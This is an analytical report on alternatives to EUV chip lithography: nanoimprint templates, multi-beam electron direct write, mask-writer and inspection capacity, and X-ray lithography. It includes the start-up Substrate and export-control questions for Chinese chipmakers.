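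Logic research is at an earlier stage. Canon (2024) announced that it shipped a tool in September 2024 to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, for research and prototypes. Resnick thanks Intel for some of the data in his 2026 presentation, but does not say that Intel plans to use the tool in production. SPIE's *Novel Patterning Technologies 2026* (2026) lists a paper on process integration "toward" half-pitches of 10 to 19 nm, which suggests that the finest patterns are still in development.

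Canon may find flattening wafers an easier use for the same inkjet and pressing technology, because the flat glass plate it presses onto them has no fine features to break. In January, Canon (2026) announced that it could level an entire 300 mm wafer to within 5 nm this way. Flatter wafers would improve EUV and immersion lithography by helping scanners keep the pattern in focus, but the process would not replace either.

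### New templates for 2027

In December 2025, Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) announced a template with lines 10 nm wide for logic chips of the 1.4 nm generation (DNP, 2025). It plans mass production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. DNP wrote a pattern with an electron beam, then used self-aligned double patterning (SADP) to make the lines, according to IBS Electronics' *DNP's 10nm Nanoimprint Template Signals a New Path Beyond EUV*. This moves the extra patterning steps from every wafer to the original template, where DNP needs to do them only once.

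DNP says the template could "replace a portion of the EUV lithography process", according to van Gerven (2025), in *DNP unveils 10 nm nanoimprint template for next-gen chip production*. Canon also presents nanoimprint as a complement to EUV for selected layers. Tom's Hardware suggests using it for contact layers and others with looser tolerances. Contacts are among the layers where a substitute for EUV would be most valuable, but on advanced logic they also need some of the most accurate overlay. DNP's template improves resolution, which was already nanoimprint's strength, but doesn't by itself improve overlay or reduce wear.

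Canon has announced its first new 193 nm scanner since 2002, with sales due to begin in December 2026, according to *Canon возвращается в большую игру* (2026). Nanoimprint had been the only technology on Canon's roadmap beyond 248 nm scanners, according to Koch and Patel (2025). The new scanner is a dry machine, without immersion water, intended for memory, power chips and sensors, so it cannot pattern the finest layers.

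### Prinano and Chinese access to Canon's tool

Prinano, founded in Hangzhou in 2017, delivered what it calls China's first semiconductor-grade nanoimprint tool in August 2025. In June 2026, it delivered another model, the PL-AS, to a Shenzhen lidar chipmaker, according to HK01's *繞開荷蘭巨頭ASML 中國首台納米壓印光刻機交付 製造成本降9成*. The tool uses air pressure to imprint a whole 8-inch wafer at once. Prinano claims line widths below 10 nm and costs a tenth of DUV's, but HK01 notes that the company has not disclosed yields, shipments or independent tests of its first tool.

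Success with lidar chips would not show that Prinano can make advanced processors. Sreenivasan explains that imprinting a whole 300 mm wafer at once makes accurate overlay extremely difficult, because the wafer is uneven and each field that a scanner printed earlier has its own distortions. Canon imprints one field at a time for this reason. Koch and Patel consider Prinano much less mature than Canon.

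A Chinese chipmaker might also obtain Canon's machine. Koch and Patel say US export rules restrict it and Japan's probably do too, but Japan does not prohibit buyers in other countries from re-exporting it. They think SMIC or a company linked to Huawei might try it for lack of a better option. SMIC could justify spending more on templates than TSMC could, because one imprint might replace the four exposures and many of the etch steps that imec counted for a single metal layer made with immersion scanners. SMIC would still have to keep repeated defects off large AI chips.

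## Writing wafers directly with electron beams

An electron-beam writer draws a chip's pattern straight into the resist, so the chipmaker needs neither a mask nor a template. Manufacturers already use such beams to make masks and nanoimprint templates, which they write once and use many times. Using them to draw on every wafer, known as direct write, would avoid EUV light, and the beams can make finer features than any scanner. But the fastest machines so far have taken about an hour to write one layer on one wafer, compared with about 15 seconds for a scanner.

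### How the beam exposes the resist

A source emits electrons, a high voltage accelerates them, and electric or magnetic lenses focus them to a small spot on the wafer. Deflectors steer the spot across the surface. A blanker deflects the beam onto a stop wherever the resist should stay unexposed. In the resist, the beam knocks loose other electrons, which break or link the resist's molecules and so change how easily the developer dissolves them.

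Electrons also behave as waves, but at these voltages their wavelength is less than 0.02 nm, hundreds of times shorter than that of EUV light. JEOL, a Japanese maker of electron-beam tools, puts the resulting diffraction limit at nanometres or less. In practice, spot size and electron scattering limit resolution more than diffraction does. The beam spreads inside the resist, the electrons it knocks loose travel a few nanometres, and some electrons bounce back from the silicon and expose resist elsewhere. Even so, Raith sells a single-beam tool with a resolution below 5 nm, according to LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*.

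### How much charge a wafer needs

Resist needs a certain electric charge per unit of area, called the dose. The writing time is

time = dose × written area / beam current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm². Exposing half that area at a dose of 30 microcoulombs per cm² takes 10.6 millicoulombs of charge. The table shows how long different currents take to deliver this charge, ignoring the time to load and align the wafer.

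| Total current | Time per wafer |
|---|---|
| 15 nA, typical of an electron microscope | 8 days |
| 0.2 µA | 15 hours |
| 1 µA | 3 hours |
| 0.3 mA | 35 seconds, or about 100 wafers an hour |

The dose of 30 microcoulombs comes from a 2008 design by the Dutch company MAPPER, described by Slot, Wieland and colleagues in *MAPPER*. Like photons, electrons arrive at random, and if an average of N land in a given spot, the standard deviation is 1/√N of that average. Slot and colleagues wanted three standard deviations to be no more than 5% of the dose in a square 45 nm wide. That takes at least 3,600 electrons, and they chose 4,000.

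Smaller squares need as many electrons as larger ones for the same accuracy, so the dose per unit area must rise as the squares shrink. At EUV's half-pitch of 13 nm, the dose would rise twelvefold to about 360 microcoulombs per cm², and 100 wafers an hour would take about 3.5 mA instead of 0.3 mA. More sensitive resist would not help, because it would reach full exposure with fewer electrons, making random errors larger.

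Chipmakers could tolerate more variation in the dose, but only up to a point. Chris Mack gives an example in *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?*, in which a spot fails to print if it receives fewer than half the average number of chemical events. To keep failures to about one in a billion, the average must be six standard deviations above that threshold:

N = (6 / (1 − 0.5))² = 144

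With an average of 100 events, failures would be about 300 times more common.

### Why one beam cannot carry more

Electrons repel each other, so a beam with more current spreads out more and blurs the pattern. Slot and colleagues put the typical maximum at 0.2 µA per beam for a resolution of 45 nm. Reaching 0.3 mA would therefore take at least 1,500 beams. MAPPER planned to use 13,000 beams of only 12 nA each, because the brightness of its source limited how much current it could focus into a spot 31 nm wide.

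Current also heats the wafer. MAPPER designed its machine for 150 µA, which delivers 15 watts at 100 kilovolts but 0.75 watts at 5 kilovolts. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree, so warming a field 26 mm wide by a tenth of a degree stretches it by 7 nm. MAPPER chose 5 kilovolts to limit this error.

### Tennant's law

In the 1990s, Donald Tennant compared the speed and resolution of many lithography methods and found that

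area written per second = k × R⁵

where R is the size of the smallest feature. Halving the feature size therefore makes writing 32 times slower. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law, Part 2* gives k as about 4.3 per nm³ per second in 1995. At that value, covering a 300 mm wafer would take 19 days at a resolution of 100 nm and nearly three years at 45 nm. Better machines have raised k since then.

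Mack explains the fifth power with the same counting statistics. Suppose a beam's spot becomes half as wide while its current per unit of area stays the same. The wafer now has four times as many spots, and each receives a quarter of the current. The resist must also be half as thick, so it catches half as many of the passing electrons. Together, these changes make the machine 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 times slower. Adding beams raises k, but Mack argues that a machine with many beams still slows down just as steeply as its features shrink.

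Optical scanners long avoided this trade-off because they had plenty of light and exposed a large area at once. Mack estimates that an immersion scanner exposes about 100 billion pixels at the same time. EUV scanners have less light, so they are starting to face the same trade-off. Mack calculates that using High-NA EUV to make features 0.6 times as large would require a source 4.6 times as intense to maintain the same speed.

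### Controlling thousands of beams

A direct-write machine has no mask to supply the pattern, as a scanner does, so it has to send every detail to the beams as data. MAPPER divided each 45 nm square into 400 pixels so that it could place edges accurately. A field of 26 by 33 mm therefore contained 170 trillion pixels, which the machine had to write in 1.7 seconds. That is 100 trillion pixels a second, or about 7.6 billion for each beam.

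A later version used 13,260 beams, each split into 49 smaller ones, and needed 3.5 gigabits of data a second for each beam, according to de Boer, Dansberg and colleagues in *MAPPER progress towards a High Volume Manufacturing EBDW system*. Together, the beams needed 46 terabits a second. To correct for small errors in the beams' positions and for distortions of the wafer, 1,560 programmable chips had to recalculate 8 terabytes of pattern data in four seconds.

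The beams must also have the same size and strength, and they must not drift while writing. In MAPPER's design, each beam wrote a strip 2 µm wide, so a long line could pass through strips written by many beams. A failed beam would leave the same strip blank in every field on the wafer. MAPPER planned to scan each wafer twice so that other beams could fill such gaps, which doubled the current needed.

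Keeping the beams uniform was hard in MAPPER's first demonstrator, which had 110 beams. Of these, 99 reached the test piece and 72 wrote clear 45 nm lines. Another 25 were out of focus, and two had broken optical fibres. In a second test with 40 nm lines, the average width varied little from beam to beam, but the width within each beam's pattern varied by 7 nm (three standard deviations), against a limit of 4 nm. Slot and colleagues attributed this variation to beam spots that were 45 nm wide instead of 31 nm.

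### MAPPER and REBL

MAPPER planned to build units that each processed 10 wafers an hour and to group several of them in the space of one scanner. In 2012, its chief executive promised a machine that year that would process one wafer an hour, which the company could later raise to 10, according to eeNews Europe's *Multibeam lithography tool demonstrated to meet industry requirements*.

The company introduced its first product, the FLX-1200, in 2016 and installed it at Leti, a French research institute. The machine had 65,000 beams, a tenth as many as the full design. By 2017, its beam current was high enough to write a wafer in 85 minutes, and it could print lines with a half-pitch of 42 nm. Neighbouring strips were misaligned by up to about 12 nm, more than a quarter of a line's width. In a separate test, the machine exposed 100 fields of 5 by 5 mm, less than 4% of the wafer, in under an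 hour.

As EUV became practical, MAPPER looked for a market that scanners could not serve. In March 2018, Leti and Mapper (2018) announced a way to write a unique code into every chip to improve security. A mask cannot do this because it prints the same pattern each time. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Bits&Chips that this market amounted to at most one tool a year, mainly for the US military.

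MAPPER went bankrupt on 28 December 2018. It had about 270 employees and had struggled for years to raise money, and the Dutch government had demanded repayment of its loans, according to Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet, wellicht doorstart* (2018). The next month, ASML agreed to buy MAPPER's intellectual property and said it would offer jobs to MAPPER's engineers (ASML, 2019). ASML did not continue the lithography work, but saw a possible use for the technology in inspecting chips.

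The American company KLA tried a different design called REBL (reflective electron-beam lithography), with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It reflected one broad beam from a chip whose tiny electrodes acted as mirrors that could be switched on and off, rather than blocking separate beams. DARPA's target was five to seven wafers an hour at a half-pitch of 45 nm, according to *REBL* by Petric, Bevis and colleagues, who thought the machine would have to reach 16 nm to succeed commercially. KLA later aimed for 100 wafers an hour, but Zywno (2016), in *Electron beam throughput from raster to imaging*, puts the writing speed at about one wafer an hour.

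KLA ended the project in 2014 because the company could not persuade the industry to fund it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*. TSMC had invested in multi-beam lithography but was also pursuing EUV, and most other chipmakers had little interest. More money might have produced faster machines, but when the two projects ended, their machines were still at least a hundred times slower than a scanner, and the projects had yet to solve the problems of writing finer features.

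### Multibeam's current machines

Multibeam, a Californian company, sells a simpler design with fewer beams. Its new MBX system has about 18 miniature columns, each with its own beam, and can write features of 30 nm and below on 300 mm wafers. The previous model handled 200 mm wafers and had a resolution of 80 nm. The contract chipmaker SkyWater received the first unit of that model for prototypes and small production runs. In July 2026, Multibeam (2026) announced that National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan had ordered an MBX, with shipment planned for 2027. The university will use it to develop connections between chips in the same package and to work on projects with Taiwanese chipmakers.

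Multibeam's claims about speed are hard to compare. LaPedus reports that the MBX is 10 times as productive as single-beam tools, but Semiconductor Digest gave a figure of more than 100 times for the earlier model. The two claims may refer to different single-beam machines or different patterns. Burn Lin, the former TSMC vice president who is now a professor at the university, praised the system's speed only relative to single-beam tools.

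By a rough estimate based on the current limit, the machine would take about 50 minutes to write half of a 300 mm wafer at 30 microcoulombs per cm² if each of 18 beams carried 0.2 µA. It could write coarser patterns faster because wider beams can carry more current. Multibeam's president, Ken Macwilliams, says the company's intended markets, which include packaging, photonics and quantum computing, do not need EUV.

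### Chinese direct-write tools

In August 2025, Zhejiang University's Xizhi system entered testing as China's first commercial electron-beam writer, according to the Hangzhou government's *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (2025). It accelerates electrons through 100 kilovolts and is mainly for research on quantum chips. HostZealot's *China Sharpens Its Tools for the Chip Race* (2025) reports that its developers claim a line width of 8 nm and an alignment accuracy of 0.6 nm. If these figures are correct, Xizhi has finer resolution than an EUV scanner. But Zuhair's *China Reportedly Develops Lithography Machine* reports that it takes hours to produce a single output and cannot compete with EUV in production.

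The Beijing company Opto-Edu (2026) launched another research tool in March, with a spot of 2 nm or less and a scanning rate of 50 megahertz. At one spot per cycle, with spots 10 nm apart, it would need 82 days to cover half of a 300 mm wafer. Such tools give Chinese laboratories an alternative to imported equipment, but they add almost nothing to the country's capacity to make processors.

### How far direct write is from volume production

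The FLX-1200 offers the clearest comparison because its speed and overlay were both measured. The scanner figures below are ASML's ratings.

| | Half-pitch | Wafers per hour | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPER FLX-1200 | 42 nm | 0.7 | 15 to 25 nm |
| Immersion scanner (NXT:2100i) | about 40 nm | 295 | 1.3 nm |
| Upgraded EUV scanner (NXE:3800E) | 13 nm | 230 | 0.9 to 1.1 nm |

The immersion scanner is 400 times as fast as the FLX-1200 at about the same resolution. The EUV scanner is more than 300 times as fast and prints much finer lines. To match its half-pitch with the same number of electrons per feature, the FLX-1200 would need 10 times the dose, which widens the gap to a factor of more than 3,000. If the EUV scanner processed only 75 wafers an hour, as Patel assumes, a chipmaker would still need about 1,100 machines like the FLX-1200 to replace it. Both estimates are optimistic, because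 they assume that MAPPER could have focused the same current into much smaller spots.

Direct write makes more sense when a chipmaker needs only a few wafers or wants every chip to be different. Engineers can test a new design without waiting for masks and try many versions on one wafer. Chipmakers can also give each chip its own identification code or make small batches for customers who will pay for a long exposure.

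The use most relevant to the EUV shortage is cutting lines made with DUV. Cuts cover little of the wafer, so a machine that moves directly from one to the next can save time. MAPPER's beams swept the whole surface, so its machine took an hour however sparse the pattern was. If the cuts are about 20 nm wide and cover 5% of the wafer, 4,000 electrons per square require a dose of about 150 microcoulombs per cm². The total charge falls only by half, to 5.4 millicoulombs per wafer, because the higher dose cancels most of the saving in area. Eighteen beams of 0.2 µA would take 25 minutes to deliver it, but beams this fine probably could not carry that much current. The cuts would also need an overlay error of about 1 nm, so MAPPER's machine would have been too inaccurate for this work as well as too slow.

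## Making the masks and templates

Electron beams are too slow to draw every wafer but fast enough to draw masks. If an electron-beam writer takes 10 hours to make a mask that prints 100,000 wafers, the writing adds 0.36 seconds per wafer. Multipatterning and nanoimprint both depend on these writers. Multipatterning needs more masks for each new chip design, while nanoimprint needs replacement templates because they wear out as they pattern wafers.

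### How a mask is made

A DUV mask is a six-inch-square quartz plate covered with a thin film that blocks light. An EUV mask has an absorbing film on top of a mirror of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers. The mask maker coats the plate with an electron-sensitive resist, then writes the pattern at four times its final size over an area of up to 104 by 132 mm.

Older mask writers draw one small shape at a time with a single beam, so complicated patterns take longer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Market Heats Up* gives an average write time of 9.6 hours per mask in 2015, but 18 to 72 hours for complex masks.

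A multi-beam writer starts with one wide beam and passes it through a plate with hundreds of thousands of holes. At each hole, electrodes called a blanker switch the beam on and off. Lenses then shrink the array of beams by a factor of 200 and project it onto the mask, which moves underneath. The beams sweep the entire pattern area, so a complicated pattern takes no longer to write than a simple one. The first production model had 262,000 beams, according to IMS Nanofabrication's *IMS and JEOL partner to provide world’s 1st production Multi-Beam Mask Writer* (2017). The latest has 590,000 and writes EUV masks for 2 nm chips more than 10 times faster than older writers, according to *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (2026) by Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, who all work for IMS, the Austrian company that makes the machine.

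Koch and Patel put the minimum time to write a modern mask at eight hours. Tekscend Photomask (2024) gives 7 to 12 hours for complex designs on the multi-beam writer it installed in Dresden. EUV masks take longer. *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development* (Peters and Stolberg, 2023) reports that Samsung's Sang-Hee Lee put the time at 14 to 18 hours at a 2023 conference.

After writing the pattern, the mask maker develops the resist, etches the film beneath it and strips off the remaining resist. An inspection tool then scans the mask and compares it with the design, or compares two chip patterns on the mask that should be identical. A repair tool can use an electron beam and a gas to etch away surplus material or deposit missing material.

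EUV masks are harder to inspect than DUV masks because some defects lie inside the mask's mirror and may show up only in EUV light. In the *12th eBeam initiative survey* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024), mask specialists predicted that the share of EUV masks inspected with EUV light would rise from 30% in 2023 to 63% in 2026. DUV masks do not need EUV inspection, so a chipmaker limited to multipatterning can do without EUV inspection tools, which are among the most specialised machines in the mask industry.

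### Who makes the machines

IMS and the Japanese company NuFlare make the multi-beam mask writers. IMS builds the part that produces and controls the beams, and JEOL supplies the platform that holds and moves the mask. Intel owns most of IMS. In 2023 Intel agreed to sell about 10% of IMS to TSMC at a valuation of $4.3 billion, according to I-Connect007's *Intel to Sell Minority Stake in IMS Nanofabrication Business to TSMC* (2023). NuFlare released its MBM-2000 in 2021. Its MBM-4000, designed for the 1.4 nm generation, won an industry award in June 2026, according to Washinmura's *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (2026). The main suppliers of inspection tools are KLA and the Japanese company Lasertec, which sells the machines that use EUV light.

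IMS had 50 multi-beam writers in the field by June 2023. Intel (2023) describes the writer only as a "multimillion-dollar machine". According to JEOL's annual securities report (*有価証券報告書*) of June 2026, the division that includes its mask-writing business had ¥48.4 billion of unfilled orders at the end of March, after selling ¥48.1 billion of equipment in the previous year. That suggests an average wait of about a year for delivery, although the division also sells other machines.

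Mask writers were not in short supply at that point. JEOL reported that demand for multi-beam writers was recovering slowly because its main customers had resumed investment late. Demand will probably rise. In a survey by the industry group eBeam Initiative (2025), 88% of respondents expected purchases of multi-beam writers to increase over the next three years. High-NA EUV will also require more mask writing because its exposure field is half the usual size, so a layer of the largest chips needs two masks.

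### Multipatterning needs more masks per design

Before EUV, some chips needed more than 100 masks, according to Aki Fujimura, head of the mask-software company D2S, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*. A DUV-only process with N5's density would again need that many, because 30 to 56 immersion masks would replace 10 to 14 EUV masks. If an immersion mask takes 10 hours to write and an EUV mask takes 16, each design needs 140 to 336 more hours of writing time. A mask writer that runs 90% of the time has about 7,900 hours a year, enough to supply the extra hours for 23 to 56 new designs.

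Production volume adds little to this. At Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, making 50 gigawatts of AI processors a year would take 2.75 million wafers. If each set of masks lasts 100,000 wafers, that would wear out about 28 sets a year. Writing 28 sets, each with 20 EUV and 50 DUV masks, would keep about three mask writers busy. Memory and new designs would require more writers, but even several times as many would be a small share of the machines IMS had sold by 2023. Immersion scanners and yield would therefore limit multipatterning long before mask writing did.

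Koch and Patel put the price of a mask at between $100,000 and more than $1 million. If a DUV-only design needs 30 more masks at $300,000 each, the extra masks add $9 million, or $90 per wafer over 100,000 wafers. The real difference is probably smaller because EUV masks are more expensive. Joe English of Intel told the 2023 conference that EUV had raised the cost of masks per product about fourfold.

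This cost is harder to recover on products made in small numbers. Spread over 1,000 wafers, the same $9 million would add $9,000 to each. Harry Levinson gives military electronics as an example, since upgrading the B-2 bomber fleet would take only 19 chips plus replacements. AI processors are made in very large numbers, so mask costs are unlikely to stop anyone from making them with DUV.

### Copying nanoimprint templates

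A template carries the pattern at its final size, so its area is a sixteenth of a mask's. Fujimura says the writing time also falls to a sixteenth, which would turn eight hours into half an hour. In practice a template probably takes longer, because its resist needs a higher dose and its smallest features are finer. Koch and Patel estimate that these features would be about 20 nm wide, compared with 40 nm on the most advanced masks.

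Template makers avoid writing every template by copying a master in two stages:

1. A multi-beam writer draws the pattern in resist on a quartz plate, and the template maker etches it into the material below. This plate is the master.
2. A special imprint tool presses the master into resist on a blank quartz plate. The template maker etches the pattern through a chromium film and into the quartz, making a submaster.
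3. The same tool presses the submaster into resist on more blanks, which the template maker etches to make the working templates that print wafers.

Canon's copying tool, the FPA-1100NR2, has a target speed of four templates an hour. According to Resnick, these tools are at a DNP factory and at Canon's site in Utsunomiya, and DNP also has an older model.

Copying preserves the positions of features better than their widths. Resnick measured three copies of one master at 322 points. Position errors were within about 1.2 nm (three standard deviations), and the copies differed from one another by 0.3 to 0.4 nm. Line widths varied by 0.3 to 0.7 nm on masters but by 1.1 nm on a copy, and the widths of small holes on copies varied by 1.3 to 1.7 nm.

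### Templates for one fab

A fab that started 50,000 wafers a month and imprinted ten layers on each would make 500,000 wafer passes a month. If each working template lasted 50 wafers, the fab would use up 10,000 templates a month. If it printed the same ten layers with masks that lasted 100,000 wafers each, it would wear out five masks a month.

The table shows how many machines would be needed if each ran 90% of the time. It compares writing every template directly, at half an hour or eight hours each, with copying templates at four an hour. The last column is based on an inspection time of two hours per template.

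| Template life | Templates a month | Writers at half an hour each | Writers at eight hours each | Copying tools | Inspection tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wafers | 10,000 | 7.6 | 122 | 3.8 | 30 |
| 500 wafers | 1,000 | 0.8 | 12 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 2,000 wafers | 250 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A writer that takes eight hours per template could make only about 80 a month. With copying, it has to write only ten masters per design. Submasters should not limit output either, because a template that lasts 50 wafers makes about 5,000 imprints, and an equally durable submaster could produce thousands of working templates.

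Even with copying, the template maker would have to etch and clean every template. If each one lasted 50 wafers, the fab would use 120,000 a year, all made from the same kind of quartz plate as DUV masks. Each template would have to cost less than $900 in total, the earlier estimate of what a chipmaker could pay before nanoimprint lost its cost advantage over EUV. Inspection alone would use up the entire $900 if the tool cost about $18 million, lasted five years and spent two hours on each template.

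### Why inspection is the bottleneck

At 25 wafers an hour, one station of Canon's imprint tool would wear out a template with a 50-wafer lifetime in two hours. Koch and Patel say that inspecting a template also takes about two hours, so each station would need its own inspection tool. They conclude that equipping a single modern fab this way would take roughly as many mask inspection tools as the world produces in a year.

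The example fab would need 30 inspection tools for ten layers, or 76 if it imprinted as many layers as TSMC exposes with EUV on N3B. World output of these tools can be roughly estimated from sales of mask writers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i*, Micron's Glen Scheid says purchases of inspection tools follow purchases of writers. IMS sold 50 writers in about seven years, or about seven a year. If mask makers bought two to four advanced inspection tools for each of those writers, they bought 14 to 28 a year.

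Koch and Patel's claim is therefore plausible for advanced inspection tools and a template life of 50 wafers, but it depends heavily on how long templates last. If they lasted 500 wafers, as Canon says they do, three tools would be enough for ten layers.

The claim also assumes that a suitable inspection tool exists. Resnick says electron-beam inspection has acceptable resolution but is too slow, while optical inspection is fast enough but lacks resolution. The template's small area does not speed up inspection much, because the tool has to find defects a quarter as wide as those that matter on a mask, so it has about as many points to check. Resnick also shows a successful repair of a 32 nm pattern from 2008 but says repair of finer patterns is largely untested.

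Koch and Patel expect chipmakers to inspect the master and only a sample of the copies. Whether this works depends on how often copying introduces a defect. If 1% of working templates had a fatal defect and each chip filled the whole field, a chipmaker would lose about 10% of its chips over ten layers. Canon's target for the copying tool is 0.002 particles per template, which would reduce the loss to 2% if particles were the only cause. Inspecting every copy would hardly be worthwhile at that rate, but Canon's figure is a target, not a measured result.

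Chipmakers could also find template defects by inspecting the printed wafers, because a template defect appears in the same place in every field. But a template that lasts 50 wafers might wear out before the results came back. A longer template life would reduce the number of templates needed and give engineers time to catch a bad one.

### What China can obtain and make

The United States and Japan both restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. KLA is American, while NuFlare, Lasertec and JEOL are Japanese. IMS is Austrian, but its American owner and Japanese platform supplier give both governments some influence over its sales. Trojer and colleagues name five leading manufacturers that rely on fast mask writing (Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC), none of them Chinese.

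Quartr's *JEOL Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) reports that JEOL partly blamed tighter export controls for a 39% fall in sales between April and June 2026, but does not specify which products the controls affected. JEOL's Shanghai subsidiary services its industrial equipment, the category that includes mask writers, so some Chinese mask makers may already have older JEOL machines.

Older mask writers are probably good enough for multipatterning. A 40 nm line on the wafer is 160 nm wide on the mask. Masks also carry smaller shapes that sharpen the printed image, but mask makers produced such patterns before multi-beam writers existed. SMIC has three 7 nm-class processes, so it can get the masks it needs. If an older writer took 24 hours per mask, a set of 112 would take 16 weeks on one machine or less than two weeks on ten. The long writing time would delay new chips but would not slow production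 of existing ones.

China's own research pattern-writing tools are much too slow to replace these machines. At the speed assumed earlier, Opto-Edu's tool would take 16 days to cover half the pattern area of a mask, and nearly five years to do the same for a set of 112 masks. Covering half of a nanoimprint master would take only one day. If such a tool could place features within about a nanometre of their intended positions across the whole field, one machine could supply the masters for several designs a year.

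A Chinese chipmaker that obtained Canon's imprint tool through another country would also need a tool for copying templates or a steady supply of templates from Japan. Without the copying tool, the ten-layer fab would have to import 10,000 templates a month if each lasted 50 wafers, and Japan could stop production within weeks by blocking the shipments.

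## X-ray, free-electron-laser and atom-beam lithography

X-ray lithography was an early attempt to print chips with wavelengths far shorter than ultraviolet. One weakness was that it, too, needed masks with patterns the same size as those printed on the chip. The idea has returned, alongside plans to make EUV light with particle accelerators, print with beams of atoms, or let polymers form part of the pattern. Most claims about these methods come from young companies, and outsiders have been able to check few of them.

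### Proximity X-ray lithography

X-rays have wavelengths of about 0.01 to 10 nm. Hardly any material bends or reflects them, so engineers in the 1980s and 1990s used no lenses. They held a mask a few micrometres above the wafer, and the X-rays cast its shadow on the resist. The mask was a thin membrane patterned with a heavy metal that absorbs X-rays. According to *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025), MIT researchers made the first working devices this way in 1972, and IBM built chips with X-rays in the 1990s.

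The mask cast a shadow of its own size, so it had to carry the pattern at final size. Any errors in the mask also printed at full size, whereas a scanner shrinks them fourfold. The membrane also had to hold its shape to within nanometres while supporting the metal.

The gap between mask and wafer was a harder limit. An opening of width W spreads waves of wavelength λ by an angle of roughly λ/W, so the shadow blurs more as the gap widens. The largest tolerable gap is proportional to

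W² / λ

With X-rays of about 1.3 nm, printing a 50 nm feature requires a gap of less than about 4 micrometres between the mask and the wafer, and a 25 nm feature requires a gap of 1 micrometre. At EUV's half-pitch of 13 nm, the gap would need to be about a quarter of a micrometre, and almost any dust particle would touch both surfaces. Researchers printed their smallest features by pressing a flexible mask against the wafer, which exposes the mask to the same kind of damage that nanoimprint templates suffer. Shorter wavelengths allow a wider gap, but their photons knock loose faster electrons, which travel further through the resist and blur the pattern.

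The best X-ray source was a storage ring, an accelerator in which electrons emit X-rays as magnets steer them in a circle. *Optimizing a synchrotron based x-ray lithography system for IC manufacturing* (Kovacs, Speiser and colleagues, 1990) described such a ring as realistic for production, with most of its scientific and technological problems either solved or under study. But a chipmaker would have had to pay for the whole ring before printing its first wafer.

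Chipmakers dropped X-ray lithography mainly because they never needed it. *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X‐Ray Lithography* (Physics Today, 1991) predicted that optical printing would reach line widths a little below 250 nm and that memory chips of 256 megabits or more would probably require X-rays. But optical immersion scanners now print lines of about 40 nm. Some companies kept working on X-rays for years. *Principles of Lithography* (Levinson, 2005) cites a 1998 paper on Canon's work on an X-ray machine for volume production.

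### Substrate

Substrate, a San Francisco start-up that announced its technology in October 2025, says it has built an X-ray tool that rivals High-NA EUV. *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (Hutcheson, 2025) reports that the company had raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation. heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* reports that the company has a team of about 50 and has not disclosed the tool's wavelength.

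Substrate says an accelerator produces the X-rays and a series of polished optics carries them to the wafer. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* infers that these optics are mirrors set at a shallow angle to the beam, because they would absorb X-rays that hit them at steeper angles. Substrate's description mentions neither a mask nor a resist. Without a mask, the machine would be a direct-write tool and far too slow for production.

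Substrate has published two images. One shows lines 12 nm wide with 13 nm between the ends of neighbouring lines, and the other shows irregularly placed holes 12 nm across with a minimum pitch of 30 nm. The spaces between the lines are 24 nm wide, so the pitch is 36 nm. That is coarser than the limit of low-NA EUV, which Patel and colleagues put at about 28 nm, and than the 20 to 22 nm they say 2 nm and 1 nm processes require. The gaps between line ends are more impressive, because low-NA EUV leaves gaps of about 25 nm. Patel and colleagues also consider the holes very good. Substrate also showed SemiAnalysis an unpublished example of dense patterns, but it was unclear whether these were only in the resist or etched into a film.

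The company gave further figures to SemiAnalysis rather than in a peer-reviewed paper:

| | Substrate's claim | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay | 1.6 nm or less | 0.9 nm on ASML's latest EUV scanners |
| Variation in line width across a wafer | 0.25 nm | 0.7 nm on ASML's NXE:3800E |
| Roughness of line edges | 1 nm or less | |
| Local variation in feature width | 1.5 nm or less | |

The overlay figure is worse than an immersion scanner's 1.3 nm, and it is unclear whether it applies to layers printed on one machine or on different machines, which are harder to align. The variation across the wafer is so small that ordinary measuring equipment could not confirm it. The list leaves out defect density and wafers per hour.

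Substrate says its wafers will cost half as much as today's. It also says they will cost about $10,000 by 2030, when it expects other chipmakers' wafers to cost $100,000. The claims of half today's cost and $10,000 are consistent if an advanced wafer now costs about $20,000. Patel and colleagues modelled a 5 nm process with the most favourable assumptions and found a saving of 25%, which would cut the cost of a $20,000 wafer to $15,000. Lithography makes up only about 30% of the cost of an advanced chip, so even a free X-ray tool could not halve the cost unless it also eliminated many deposition and etching steps or Substrate made the rest of the factory cheaper. Patel and colleagues estimate that the tool would cost about $40 million. That may not include the whole accelerator, because accounts differ on whether it is compact or as large as a factory.

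Specialists also say that resists made for EUV do not suit X-rays and that nobody mass-produces the mirrors. They add that X-rays can pass through the resist and damage the transistors below, which matters most for the wiring layers printed after the transistors are finished.

Some doubts concern the company itself. Fox Chapel Research, an outside analyst, likened Substrate to a fraud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized*. The analyst considered the published patterns elementary and pointed out that the founders had no semiconductor experience. These points justify suspicion but don't prove fraud. Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and an expert on X-ray beams, said of the company that "they know what they're doing", according to Slashdot. Substrate has also exposed wafers at US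 national laboratories. Patel and colleagues heard from outside contacts that the tool is genuine, but SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, so it is not fully independent.

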